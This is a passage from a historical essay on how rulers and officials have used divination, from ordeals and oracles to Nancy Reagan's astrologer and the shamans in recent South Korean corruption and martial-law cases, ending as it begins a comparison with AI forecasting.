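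Leeson explains trial by ordeal differently. In medieval Europe a suspect might have to put a hand in boiling water, and people believed that God would protect the innocent. A guilty man who believed this expected a burn, so he had reason to confess or settle, while an innocent man expected to be safe and could agree to the test. The court therefore learned something from the suspect's choice before anyone touched the water. Unlike the other benefits described so far, this one gives real information, although it comes from the suspect's belief, not the water.

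Esarhaddon's queries about disloyal courtiers could have worked in this way, since a plotter who believed the sun god was about to name him might have fled or confessed. But the courtiers would have had to know that the king was asking, and a king who trusted liver omens would have preferred to ask secretly to avoid warning plotters.

### A verdict without an author

Several of these cases fit Boyer's theory that people trust a verdict more when it doesn't seem to come from someone with a stake in it. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, points out that Moore had noticed something similar among the Naskapi, where the decision about where to hunt "does not represent a purely personal choice". The blog groups burnt bones with yarrow stalks, poisoned fowls, algorithms and chemical reactions, because all of them let someone make a statement without appearing to be its source.

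Boyer gives two examples from the Central African village where he did fieldwork: a man who is always exhausted and a woman who has had several miscarriages. Doctors have treated both, and everyone understands that something in their bodies is not working. The villagers want to know why this happened to these two people, and why now, and they think the answer may be a witch. A villager who names a witch will seem to be pursuing a grudge, but an accusation based on how pebbles land when thrown on the ground doesn't raise that suspicion. Boyer argues that accepting the result does most villagers little harm, though it does harm whoever is blamed, like the woman with the beads.

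If Boyer is right, people should prefer diviners who have no connection with the case, and Hong reports that many do. The Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro go to diviners in other villages, and the Gisu of Uganda choose distant ones who have not heard the local gossip. But this preference also fits Hong's own view that people want competence, because a stranger who describes your troubles correctly must have some skill, while a neighbour may already have heard about them.

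Hong retells a Gisu consultation observed by the anthropologist Suzette Heald. A schoolboy, Charles, and his brother consulted a diviner, Juma, about Charles's illness. Juma suggested one cause after another, and Charles rejected them all, including a list of women who might have bewitched him. Charles later admitted that he did suspect witchcraft and that one of the names was possible, but he had kept quiet because he wanted Juma to tell him. The verdict had to come impartially from Juma's art and also match what Charles already believed.

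An ordinary coin is as impartial as a liver, yet nobody takes a coin toss as evidence of who bewitched a schoolboy. People also need some account of how the sign could reveal the answer. The anthropologist Matthews makes this point about "six lines prediction", a Chinese method that derives answers from a fixed system of correspondences. Its explicit theory of causes makes it look like science, and its mathematics makes the result seem not to come from the diviner. Matthews thinks this probably helps it flourish even though the authorities classify it as superstition.

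### How legitimacy protects a manipulator

A sign that seems to have no human author is also useful to a ruler who has already made up his mind. In 44 BC, a few months after Julius Caesar's murder, a comet appeared over Rome, and many Romans took it as a sign that Caesar had become a god. Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, said that it was Caesar's soul rising to heaven, which implied that the gods favoured Caesar's heir. He was already claiming Caesar's inheritance when the comet appeared.

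The Yongzheng Emperor of China, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, faced rumours that he had usurped the throne. When the Yellow River, normally thick with mud, ran unusually clear, he announced that his dead father was showing approval from the other world. Hong quotes the historian Mark Elvin, who calls this "tortuous nonsense" but concludes that the emperor must have expected many people to believe it, since otherwise he risked mockery. Elvin considers it a mystery what the emperor himself believed. If a ruler uses signs as cover for decisions he has already made, we would expect him to publicise the good signs, suppress the bad ones and keep the same plans whatever the diviners report.

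The weak could use the same protection. Chinese officials who would not have dared to criticise the emperor in their own names could do so by interpreting an eclipse.

But whatever makes a verdict look impartial also makes tampering hard to see. If a minister gives bad advice, the king can ask for his reasons, compare them with the minister's interests and dismiss him. An oracle that answers yes or no gives no reasons, and its mistakes look like ordinary bad luck. Suppose an honest oracle says yes half the time, and a courtier can force a yes but does so only in the four consultations out of twenty that matter to him. The court should then expect about 12 yeses instead of 10, but an honest oracle would give 12 or more in about a quarter of such sets of twenty. A clerk with a record of all twenty answers would have no good reason to suspect him.

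Strict procedures can also help a manipulator. In Taiwan, people who put a question to a god by throwing *poe*, a pair of divining blocks, typically need three positive answers in a row. Hong compares each throw to a coin toss, which would give an option only a one-in-eight chance of approval. If a court adopted this rule, a minister who wanted war could ask whether the army may stay at home, and seven times in eight the answer would be no.

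Chance devices may also have decided less than they seemed to. Some scholars think the Pythia drew lots, which limited her to affirming or denying what the client had asked. *A Reconsideration of the Pythia’s Use of Lots* disputes this, using recent studies of living diviners. If her clients could discuss the answer with her, the discussion could have influenced it even when the lots were drawn fairly.

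In an interview for CaMP Anthropology, Zeitlyn says that where texts set out the procedure, a diviner has to follow it carefully, because other diviners may otherwise call his opinion worthless. This check would expose a diviner who misread the blocks or skipped a throw, but it would not stop the minister from influencing the result by wording the question himself, even if the diviner followed the procedure exactly.

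## Joan Quigley and the Reagan White House schedule

A ruler can share the blame for a decision with a god only if people know that he consulted one. Nancy Reagan, whose husband Ronald was president of the United States from 1981 to 1989, took an astrologer's advice on his schedule and kept it secret for seven years. She cannot have wanted the advice to justify his decisions to the public, because the news could only hurt him. The religious Right, whose votes his party needed, considered astrology anti-Christian. One Republican official worried that the story would make the couple "look like ninnies", according to a wire report reprinted in NZ Skeptics' *Reagans Take Star Gazer's Advice* (1989).

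The astrologer was Joan Quigley, a hotel owner's daughter who lived with her sister on Nob Hill in San Francisco.

### How the dates reached the White House

The television host Merv Griffin introduced Quigley to Nancy Reagan in the 1970s, and Quigley advised her during the 1980 campaign. They lost touch after Ronald Reagan won. On 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot and nearly killed him outside a Washington hotel. The Paris Review's *Joan Quigley, Ronald Reagan's Guide to the Stars* recounts that Nancy then asked Quigley whether she could have foreseen the attack, and Quigley said she could. A frightened client would have found this comforting, since it implied that Quigley could foresee the next attempt too. Nobody could check the claim, because she made it after the shooting. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *The Hidden Star*, Quigley said she already knew Reagan's horoscope "upside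 down" when he took office, but would not comment on whether she had warned of the attack.

For the next seven years Nancy Reagan consulted Quigley by telephone, usually from Camp David, the president's country retreat. She asked when it was safe to fly or when her husband should hold a news conference, and Quigley drew up charts and told her which days were good or bad. If something came up between calls, Quigley could reach the First Lady through two of her friends, Betsy Bloomingdale and Mary Jane Wick.

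Bloomingdale also passed the payments on to Quigley. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anticipating Nancy's Book, Astrologer Reaffirms Stake in Reagans' Stardom*, Quigley says she received a fixed monthly sum. But Karen Tumulty writes in her biography of Nancy Reagan, quoted in *How Nancy Reagan let her astrologer control the presidency*, that Quigley charged by the hour, with a retainer of $3,000 a month. Hourly charges would explain why Nancy once complained to a White House official that his schedule changes were costing her a lot of money.

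That official was Donald Regan, a former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, who became the president's chief of staff in 1985. At first he did not know why the First Lady objected to so many dates. After repeated clashes, Michael Deaver, an aide who had known the Reagans for two decades and had been handling her requests, told him about the astrologer. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Regan Book Blasts First Lady*, Deaver advised him to "humor" her. Regan began keeping a desk calendar with good days in green, bad days in red and "iffy" days in yellow.

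The Paris Review prints Regan's list for the first months of 1986, which includes "Jan 16–23 very bad", "March 19–25 no public exposure" and "April 21–28 stay home". For 20 January it rules out anything outside the White House because of a "possible attempt". Of the 103 days from 16 January to 28 April, 46 have some kind of warning, including every day from 7 to 25 March.

Nobody attacked Reagan on 20 January. A believer could say that he was safe because he had stayed indoors, just as a Zande could if the poison oracle had warned him against a journey. The list has no entry for 28 January, when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded and Reagan postponed that evening's State of the Union address. Quigley could have replied that she had been looking only for threats to the president. With both excuses available, hardly anything that happened in 1986 could have counted as evidence against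 the list.

### Three memoirs and a spokesman

Regan lost his job in February 1987, at the height of the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials had sold arms to Iran and diverted the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The First Lady wanted him out, and a recent telephone call between them about a press conference had ended in shouting. He learned who his successor was from a press leak. In *For the Record*, published in May 1988, he wrote that "virtually every major move and decision" the Reagans made during his time as chief of staff had first been cleared with an astrologer.

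Donald Regan had a grudge and a book to sell, and he knew less than his sweeping claim implies. Time's *Nancy Reagan's Astrologer* notes that he never found out who the woman was. He therefore heard her advice only from Nancy Reagan, and he could not have seen what happened after he left.

The White House confirmed part of his story while trying to deny it. On 3 May 1988 the president said astrology had never influenced any policy or decision in his mind. The same day his spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, conceded that for the First Lady astrology had been "part of her concern in terms of his activities" since the shooting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Denies Astrology Influenced His Decisions*. The following Monday a reporter asked Reagan whether he would go on letting horoscopes determine his schedule, and he answered, "I can't because I never did." Fitzwater then said the president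 had misunderstood the question and the First Lady had every right to consult an astrologer.

In *My Turn* (1989), Nancy Reagan called astrology a "crutch" that helped her cope with her fear. She admitted that astrology led her to change the schedule but maintained that no political decision ever depended on it. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nancy Reagan's New Book Harshly Critical of Regan* (1989), she said that by the end it was mostly habit.

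Quigley's claims grew over two years. When the story broke in May 1988, she said she had never made a decision for the Reagans and had predicted "only the climate of events". By 1989 she took credit for the president's change of heart about the Soviet Union. She went further in her memoir, *What Does Joan Say?* (1990). Skeptic's *Woo in the White House* (2014) quotes her as saying that she timed all the press conferences, most of the speeches and the take-offs and landings of Air Force One.

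Quigley had reasons to exaggerate. In 1987 she asked Nancy Reagan to acknowledge her publicly, because it would help her sell another book, and she says Nancy promised to and later withdrew the promise. But she also had reasons to say too little in 1988, when she still considered herself bound by confidentiality, like a doctor or a priest, and Nancy had just asked her not to talk to the press. Her modest early account is therefore not necessarily the true one.

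The claim that astrology influenced the White House schedule is well supported because the people it embarrassed admitted it. By 1990 Regan, Quigley and Nancy Reagan disliked one another, but they all said that the First Lady had moved events on an astrologer's advice, differing on how many.

It is less clear how much the president knew. An anonymous source in the 1988 wire report says that his wife told him which days were good and "he went along". The title of Quigley's book is supposedly the question he asked before agreeing to an important event. Nancy Reagan, however, wrote that she changed his schedule without his knowledge, and The Washington Times (2007) reports that he scoffed in his private diary at Regan's claims. He probably would not have objected to the astrology, since he carried good-luck charms and said in his 1965 autobiography that he and Nancy read an astrologer's column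 every morning. But he could have gone along with his wife's preferences about dates and still believed that astrology had never affected his decisions.

Quigley's papers, held by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, could settle some of this. *Register of the Joan Quigley papers* (Hernandez, 2018) lists items including 27 envelopes of telephone bills from 1980 to 1988, an invoice from 1984 and correspondence with the Reagans from 1987. The bills might show whether Quigley and Nancy Reagan really lost touch between the election and the shooting. They would not show what was said, and they would be a poor guide to the total number of calls, because those Nancy made from Camp David would be on the government's bill.

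### The claims about policy

Quigley's largest claim is that she brought Reagan together with Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. In 1989 she called this the most important thing she had done. She said that both Reagans still believed in the "Evil Empire", that she spent two or three hours on the telephone persuading Nancy that Gorbachev was intelligent and open to new ideas, and that Nancy then convinced the president.

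A year earlier she had denied interfering in that summit. Regan's account, however, gives her later version some support. He had no wish to flatter Quigley, and before she made the claim he wrote that Nancy had asked the astrologer to choose auspicious moments for the Geneva meetings and to draw up horoscopes of Gorbachev that might give clues to his character. Quigley's papers also include a file marked "valuable charts" that covers the dates of the summit. She therefore quite likely gave Nancy Reagan an opinion of Gorbachev, and so advised on more than timing.

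Only Quigley says that her opinion of Gorbachev changed the president's mind. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had met Gorbachev in December 1984 and said publicly that she could do business with him. Reagan trusted her judgment and did not need an astrologer to hear this view. Quigley may have read about Gorbachev in the newspapers and found in his chart what she already thought.

Her other claims about foreign policy have even less behind them:

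- In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik. Quigley says she told Nancy that the signs were "mediocre to poor" for a meeting in Washington but "fantastic" for the Icelandic capital. The summit ended without an agreement. Admirers of Reykjavik argue that it led to the next year's arms treaty, so she could still have called the forecast correct.
- In May 1985 Reagan visited a German military cemetery at Bitburg where members of the Nazi SS lay among the dead, despite furious protests. "I fixed up the Bitburg thing," Quigley told a reporter, but she would not explain how because she was saving the details for her book. Publishers Weekly's *What Does Joan Say?* lists defusing that controversy among the achievements she claimed there, along with protecting Reagan from assassins and helping to shape his plan for weapons in space. No outside evidence supports any of these.

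The treaty signing of 8 December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate medium-range nuclear missiles, is a better case, though it concerns timing. A White House official said that Nancy Reagan insisted on 1.36 p.m., while another report gave the time as 1.30. Electional astrology tends to produce such odd times, and Ottoman court astrologers once argued over a difference of about ten minutes when founding a mosque. But the official was anonymous, Regan had left months earlier, and Fitzwater said he had no detailed knowledge of it. Even if the story is true, negotiators had already settled the treaty's terms.

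Accounts conflict on whether astrology affected the timing of Reagan's colon cancer operation in 1985. Regan and Quigley both said it did. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that the president's physician, John Hutton, replied that "at no time was astrology consulted". He cited a conversation between the president and the First Lady in which the subject never came up. But if she was hiding her calls to Quigley from her husband, she would not have mentioned them in front of him and his doctor.

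### Why control of dates was enough

Quigley told Time that an astrologer only chooses the best moment for what others have already planned. The White House defended the arrangement in the same way. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Hocus-Pocus on High* countered that timing often affects policy, because a president who puts off a speech or press conference may lose a chance to influence legislators, the public or other governments. Regan considered the president's schedule the most potent tool in the White House.

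The 1986 list shows how this could happen. If a scandal had broken on 7 March and the president's staff had wanted him to answer it in public, he would have had no day without a warning until the 26th. By then newspapers and Congress would have had nearly three weeks to make up their minds without him. Quigley could have caused this delay without holding any opinion about the scandal. Bibulus obstructed Roman assemblies in much the same way by announcing that he was watching the sky, although he meant to stop his opponents' laws, while Quigley was presumably trying to keep Reagan alive.

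Regan says it did happen during Iran-Contra. In the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Stop Talking to Her Astrologer, First Lady Says*, he describes a president who was "practically immobile" after the scandal broke in November 1986 because his wife kept saying he could not go out. In February 1987, Regan and Nancy Reagan shouted at each other over a press conference he wanted, which would have been the president's first in three months. Regan was defending himself, since she blamed him for the White House's handling of the scandal. The president had also had prostate surgery that January, which was an ordinary reason to keep him at home.

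Nancy Reagan's first serious quarrel with Regan shows how hard it was to tell these reasons apart. After the president's cancer operation, Regan wanted him to give speeches and hold a press conference within two weeks. She refused, which looked to Regan like meddling. In the Los Angeles Times article *Says Aides Served Reagan Poorly; Defends Own Activism*, she explains that the doctor had prescribed six weeks of recovery.

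The staff heard the same refusal from Nancy Reagan whether the reason was a doctor's advice, an astrologer's warning or her own anxiety. Regan could not telephone Quigley to check what she had said. Nancy Reagan could have attributed her own objection to a date to her "friend", or softened a warning about an event she wanted her husband to attend. Regan wrote that the astrologer largely controlled the schedule, but he saw only the First Lady controlling it, and his account does not show how often the two women would have disagreed.

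### Who knew and why nobody stopped it

A few aides had known about the Reagans' interest in astrology since Ronald Reagan was governor of California. Deaver knew, and Regan learned later. Other officials knew only that the First Lady was strangely rigid about dates. Shortly before resigning, Regan told Vice President George Bush, who answered, "Good God. I had no idea." Bush had sat at Quigley's table at a White House dinner in April 1985, where she introduced herself as a writer from California and stepped aside whenever she saw a camera flash.

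Officials who were not told the reason for a change could not argue against it, and those who knew had little to gain by arguing. Each request was small, and moving a trip by two days was easier than quarreling with the president's wife. Deaver had concluded this long before, and Regan's dismissal must have confirmed it for everyone else. Reporting the matter to Congress or the press would have humiliated the president they worked for. Nancy Reagan also had a legitimate part in the discussion, since her husband had nearly died and officials could hardly object to her asking where he was going.

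Quigley held no office from which she could be dismissed, and she never faced Senate questioning as a cabinet nominee does. Only Nancy Reagan could end the arrangement, and she found it comforting. It ended when Donald Regan's book came out, after which Quigley defied the request to stay silent and the First Lady stopped calling.

### An outsider with the president's timetable

Staying at home made Reagan safer on the days he did so, whether or not astrology works. Moving an outing from a red day to a green one gave him no such protection, and it meant that Quigley, a private citizen in San Francisco, knew about the outing in advance. If Nancy Reagan had chosen the days by tossing a coin, they would have been at least as hard for an assassin to guess, and she would not have needed to tell anyone outside the White House.

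There is no evidence that anyone exploited the calls, but a foreign intelligence service that tapped Quigley's telephone could have learned when the president planned to travel and, if her claim about Air Force One is right, the minute he would take off. Someone who bribed or threatened her could have kept him indoors during a crisis, and nobody in the White House could have distinguished a dishonest forecast from an honest one. The Reagans had only her character to protect them. She seems to have been loyal, and she kept the secret until the press named her.

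A hostile service might also have tried to predict her advice without listening in. It would have needed Reagan's time of birth, which determines the rising sign. The business manager of Carroll Righter, an astrologer whom Reagan had called a good friend, confirmed a report that Reagan never told anyone the exact time. The manager thought this "a pretty smart move", since some people fear that others could use the information to control them. If the report is true, Quigley must have estimated the time, and a foreign astrologer would have had to arrive at the same estimate.

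British intelligence tried this kind of prediction in the Second World War. It employed Louis de Wohl, a Berlin-born astrologer who had emigrated to Britain, to work out what astrologers were telling Hitler. The method could work even if astrology was false, but only if Hitler was consulting astrologers who followed the standard rules, and historians have found no good evidence that he was consulting any. The British also used astrology as propaganda. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Astrology's allure seen as insidious*, Winston Churchill's official biographer said that the prime minister used an astrologer's prediction of a Nazi defeat to help draw the United States into the war. This fits de Wohl, whom the British sent to America in 1941 to forecast Hitler's downfall. The propaganda depended on enough Americans reading their horoscopes, whatever Hitler believed.

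## Astrologers, shamans and numerology in Asian governments since 1948

Several Asian leaders have been more open than the Reagans about consulting diviners, but there is little evidence that the advice changed their decisions. Some claims about these leaders are documented in public records or court findings, while others rest on admissions by the people involved or only on rumour. The evidence can vary even within one story, as when the hour of a ceremony is on record but nobody knows who reported the astrologer's prediction.

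Burma, now Myanmar, became independent from Britain before dawn on 4 January 1948. Open Development Mekong's *The magic in Myanmar's numbers* gives the time as 4.20 a.m., and Strangio's *Death or freedom* gives it as four o'clock. Both say astrologers chose the hour. The early hour is documented, and the astrologers' role is a safe inference because there was no ordinary administrative reason to hold the handover then. Within a year civil war had nearly destroyed the new state, but an astrologer could still claim that it would have collapsed completely after a noon ceremony.

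### Ne Win's nines

General Ne Win seized power in Burma in 1962. On 5 September 1987 his government cancelled the 25-, 35- and 75-kyat notes. It had compensated holders when it cancelled notes in 1964 and 1985, according to The Irrawaddy's *The Day Three Myanmar Banknotes Suddenly Became Worthless* (2019), but this time it paid nothing. On 22 September it issued notes for 45 and 90 kyats. Both numbers are multiples of nine, and the digits of each add up to nine, which was supposedly Ne Win's lucky number.

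The new notes are documented, but the story that an astrologer recommended them is a rumour. Now I Know's *Well-Dressed Franklins* takes it from Wikipedia, which says only that an astrologer "reportedly" gave the advice. The numbers are better evidence. Two different multiples of five up to 100, picked at random, would be 45 and 90 once in 190 tries. That calculation is fair only if people already knew of Ne Win's liking for nine, because most pairs of numbers show some pattern if people look for one afterwards. But a 45-kyat note is so inconvenient for shoppers that someone probably chose it deliberately.

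Economic and security motives explain Ne Win's 1987 cancellation of banknotes much better than numerology does. If he had wanted to rid the currency of unlucky numbers, he would also have cancelled the 1-, 5-, 10- and 15-kyat notes, which stayed in use. When he cancelled notes in 1964, he said he wanted to stop the kyat from losing value, as The Irrawaddy (2020) recounts. The regime promised to exchange up to 500 kyats per person but stopped after a few days. Cancelling notes also hurts smugglers and rebels, who keep their money in cash. Ne Win had already tried the policy twice before 1987, although The Christian Science Monitor's *For Myanmar political predictions, locals look to the stars* attributes that year's cancellation to astrological advice.

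People lost their savings because Ne Win cancelled the old notes, and they would have lost the same amount if he had replaced them with 50s and 100s. Alaincoins' *Banknotes Catalog*, a collectors' catalogue, estimates that some 75 per cent of the currency became worthless, but gives no source. Students from the provinces could not pay their fees or living costs in Rangoon, according to Burmese recollections in Global Voices' *Myanmar* (2009). The legal scholar Crouch, in *Demonetising the currency and the Constitution in Myanmar* (2021), describes the policy as part of the tipping point that led to the mass protests of 1988. Ne Win resigned that July, and soldiers crushed the uprising. In Myanmar's present constitution, the state promises not to cancel the currency again.

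### The elevens of Naypyidaw

In 2005 the generals moved the capital from Rangoon to Naypyidaw, a new city about 320 kilometres to the north. The Christian Science Monitor reports that on 11 November, at 11 a.m., 1,100 trucks carried 11 battalions and 11 ministries there. In other accounts, the first convoy of civil servants left on 6 November at 6.37 a.m., a time that people also attribute to astrologers.

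The elevens are weaker evidence if a storyteller could choose what to count. A convoy has trucks, drivers, battalions, ministries and crates, and a writer who already believes the number was significant will mention the counts that fit. The unusual hours are stronger evidence, because somebody had to order people to leave at 6.37.

An astrologer may have chosen the hour of the move to Naypyidaw without influencing the decision to build it. Construction had begun years earlier, so by November 2005 Burma's generals could only decide when to move in. The government said that it wanted a more central capital. Outsiders suggested that the generals feared an American attack from the sea, or wanted their ministries away from crowds like those that filled Rangoon in 1988. According to rumour, an astrologer warned the ruling general, Than Shwe, of such an attack. If so, the warning confirmed a fear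 he already had. The security explanations are also guesses, but unlike the choice of a lucky hour, they explain why the government would spend so much on building a city.

The Monitor also links astrological advice in 1987 to an order to grow a plant meant to sap the strength of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. The date must be wrong, because she returned to Burma only in 1988. The government campaign to plant the shrub, jatropha, came in 2005–06, and the government said it wanted the oil for fuel. The shrub's Burmese name, *kyet suu*, sounds like "Suu Kyi" reversed, which is probably enough to explain the rumour.

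Both the generals and their opponents consulted astrologers and practised *yadaya*, rites for warding off evil, according to Aung Zaw's *Burma's Yadaya Battle* (2003). After the reforms of 2011, astrologers also became newspaper columnists and commentators. Shortly before the phased election that Myanmar's latest junta began in December 2025, one of them said that most people wanted to know when the country would prosper, according to Taipei Times' *What lies ahead after Myanmar's forthcoming elections?* (2025).

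### Early elections in Sri Lanka and India

Mahinda Rajapaksa, president of Sri Lanka from 2005, openly consulted astrologers. In November 2014 he called an election for 8 January 2015, almost two years early, and his favourite astrologer, Sumanadasa Abeygunawardena, publicly predicted that he would win. Rajapaksa's health minister, Maithripala Sirisena, then left the government to stand against him and won by 51.3 per cent to 47.6, and Abeygunawardena became known around the world for his wrong prediction.

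The early election and the forecast are both documented, but it is unclear how much the forecast affected the decision. Rajapaksa's party had lost votes in a provincial election in September 2014, so he had reason to call an election before his support fell further. The opposition had looked weak until Sirisena joined it.

The forecast would have been poor evidence anyway. In 2009 Sri Lankan police arrested another astrologer, Chandrasiri Bandara, after he forecast trouble for Rajapaksa's government in an opposition newspaper. An astrologer who knew of this and saw defeat in the president's chart had good reason to say nothing. Rajapaksa could learn nothing about his chances from a prediction of victory if astrologers would have made it whatever they saw.

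The defeat damaged the astrologer's reputation more than astrology's. Rajapaksa returned as prime minister in 2019 under his brother Gotabaya. In November 2020 their health minister dropped pots of blessed water into a river to try to end the Covid pandemic. She caught the virus in January 2021.

K. Chandrashekar Rao, chief minister of the Indian state of Telangana, took a similar gamble and won. He dissolved the state assembly on 6 September 2018, about nine months early. Indian newspapers widely reported that he considered six his lucky number. His party took 88 of the 119 seats, and he was sworn in at 1.25 p.m. on 13 December, a time priests had chosen. He too had an ordinary motive, which was to separate the state election from the national one due in 2019. He also thought the design of the state secretariat was unlucky, so he had the building demolished and replaced. The new one opened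 in April 2023, and he lost the next election that December.

One win and one defeat are not enough to judge astrology. India's independent Election Commission sets polling days, so politicians can choose lucky hours only for what they control, such as filing nomination papers and taking oaths.

In 2001 India's University Grants Commission, which funds universities, invited them to teach Vedic astrology as a science. Scientists objected that the state was endorsing a superstition, and pointed to the constitution, which makes it a duty of citizens to develop a scientific temper. In 2004 the Supreme Court refused to stop the courses, mainly because it thought judges should leave curricula to academic bodies. In 2011 the Bombay High Court relied on that ruling when it rejected a request to act against astrologers' advertising.

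The Indian astrophysicist Jayant Narlikar and his colleagues also tested astrologers. They gave volunteer astrologers the birth details of schoolchildren and asked them to tell the academically gifted children from those with severe learning disabilities. The astrologers did no better than guessing. The test did not cover electional astrology, the practice of choosing lucky times for events, and a politician who takes his oath at a lucky hour might say he does it because his voters like it.

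### Park Geun-hye and the Choi family

South Korean courts have examined two presidents' dealings with people reputed to have spiritual powers. In 1974 an assassin killed the mother of the future president Park Geun-hye, whose father was then the country's dictator. Choi Tae-min, who led a small sect, befriended Park soon afterwards. According to a much repeated story, he wrote to her that her dead mother had appeared to him with messages for her. He died in 1994, and his daughter Choi Soon-sil remained Park's friend.

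Park became president in 2013. In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported finding drafts of her speeches on a tablet computer that it linked to Choi Soon-sil, who held no office. Park apologised the next day and admitted that Choi had helped with her speeches. Companies had also given about 77 billion won to two foundations that Choi controlled. The Constitutional Court removed Park from office in March 2017 for letting Choi interfere in state affairs and helping her profit from them. Choi's final sentence was 18 years. Park's sentences totalled 22 years, but she received a pardon in December 2021.

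Choi's access and the money are documented, and Park admitted that Choi helped with her speeches, but the occult claims are rumour. Many Koreans believed that Choi had held shamanist rites in the presidential palace, which Park denied in a televised address. The court did not need to settle whether the rites took place, because a president who gives a friend secret papers breaks the law either way.

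Choi Soon-sil seems never to have told Park's fortune. If the story about the letters is true, her father won Park's trust by claiming to pass on messages, and Choi inherited that trust and could use it without making prophecies herself.

### The shaman with access to the first lady

Yoon Suk Yeol, elected president in March 2022, appeared in a televised debate before the election with the Chinese character for "king" written on his palm. He said a supporter had drawn it. His wife, Kim Keon-hee, said in a phone call that she could read people better than most shamans. The call was recorded without her knowledge and released during the campaign. It is good reason to think she took such powers seriously, but it does not show whose advice she followed.

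After the election, Yoon moved the presidential office out of the Blue House, saying he wanted to be closer to the people. His predecessor had promised a similar move but dropped it. According to rumour, a spiritual teacher called Cheongong had inspected a proposed residence. Police checked security footage and found that the visitor was actually Baek Jae-kwon, an expert in *pungsu*, the Korean form of feng shui. There is no proof that he influenced the choice. Kim is on trial over alleged interference in the relocation of the residence, according to a Korea Times report of December 2026 on her latest sentence.

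The best-documented case is Jeon Seong-bae, a shaman known as Geonjin. In 2022 Yun Young-ho, a Unification Church official, gave him a diamond necklace, Chanel bags and other goods for Kim, worth about 80 million won, along with requests for government help. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of five years for Jeon and 18 months for Yun (*Supreme Court upholds prison terms for shaman, ex-Unification Church official*, The Korea Times, 2026).

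Jeon had other customers. 머니투데이's *'통일교 청탁' 건진법사, 2심서 '샤넬백 제출'에 1년 감형된 징역 5년* (2026) reports that he received about 45 million won from one company for help with a tax investigation and a criminal complaint, and 160 million won from another to promote its business. The appeal court cut his sentence from six years to five because he had confessed to some charges and handed over evidence, including a Chanel bag.

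Jeon's customers needed to believe only that the first lady would listen to him, not that he could see the future. The ambassador who recommended a gift of velvet for Ludovico Sforza's astrologer reasoned the same way, but in South Korea it is a crime to take money for a promise to influence officials. Prosecutors need not prove that the influence worked or show what any spirit said.

The courts acquitted Jeon on one charge, over 100 million won that a candidate for a provincial assembly had paid him in the hope of a nomination from Yoon's party. They did so partly because the relevant law covers people engaged in politics, and they did not think he was one. A broker who held no office could therefore fall outside the law.

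### The fortune-teller and martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which voted the decree down within hours. One of the accused planners was Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. The army had dishonourably discharged him in 2018, and he had since worked as a fortune-teller in Ansan, south of Seoul. He was close to the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun.

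Noh collected personal details of 46 intelligence agents for a unit that was to investigate supposed election fraud once martial law was in force. He also used his friendship with the minister to take 20 million won in cash and vouchers worth 6 million won from two officers who had failed to win promotion. 경향신문's *'계엄 제2수사단' 노상원, 2심서도 '징역 2년'···개인정보보호법 위반·알선수재 혐의* reports that both officers then received senior posts in the planned unit.

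A broker like this can make money without having any influence. Suppose eight officers each pay him 10 million won to put in a word with the minister, he does nothing, and the promotion board picks two of them on merit. If he refunds the other six, he keeps 20 million won, and the two grateful officers will tell their colleagues that he can secure promotions.

Lee Seon-jin, a shaman from Gunsan, told a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 that Noh had repeatedly brought her details of soldiers and asked whether they would stay loyal to him. Esarhaddon had asked the sun god much the same about his courtiers. Lee's testimony is about whom Noh trusted and does not explain why Yoon declared martial law. A diviner is rumoured to have chosen the date, but no court has found that this happened.

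The judges who convicted Yoon in February 2026 explained his actions politically. According to the summary of the judgment printed by Asia Business Daily, he had become fixated on the opposition's impeachments and budget cuts, and decided on 1 December to take control of the Assembly by force. The judges gave little weight to Noh's notebook because they could not date it. Prosecutors rely on it in their appeal to argue that the planning took at least eight months. 오마이뉴스's *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* reports that on 4 December 2026 a different appeal court, ruling on drone flights over North Korea, found that the minister had been preparing through Noh since about September 2024. If that is right, a fortune-teller helped to organise the operation, but he was also a former intelligence officer and had little need of fortune-telling to do so.

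The cases that involve the diviners stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Defendant | Case | Latest known sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon Seong-bae | Gifts and money for influence | 5 years | Final |
| Kim Keon-hee | Share manipulation and Unification Church gifts | 4 years | Final |
| Noh Sang-won | Agents' data and payments for promotion | 2 years | Final |
| Noh Sang-won | Insurrection | 18 years | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
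| Yoon Suk Yeol | Insurrection | Life | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | False campaign statements | 18 months, suspended, at first trial | Before the Supreme Court |

Kim's four-year term became final in November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court upholds Kim Keon Hee's prison term*. In December the Supreme Court confirmed another five years for other gifts, bringing her total to nine years. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty for Yoon and want 30 years in prison for Noh.

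During the 2022 campaign a newspaper reported that the shaman Jeon was working for Yoon's campaign. Yoon denied that he and his wife had met Jeon together, though telling voters about the meeting would have broken no law. In July 2026 a court found that this denial and a statement about a lawyer were false. The sentence was the smallest in the table, but if the conviction stands, Yoon's 2022 victory becomes void and his party must repay about 39.7 billion won in campaign costs, according to 박, in *尹 선거법 위반 항소심 선고…'내란 우두머리' 2심도 변론 종결*.

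## How far the precedents apply to AI advice

Nobody seems to have checked whether the astrologers and shamans of Naypyidaw, Colombo or Seoul forecast better than chance. Governments can now buy forecasts from AI companies too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government. Forecasting groups regularly test AI systems against human experts, but several scholars still compare AI with divination because they think people trust both for similar reasons.

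### The case for the comparison

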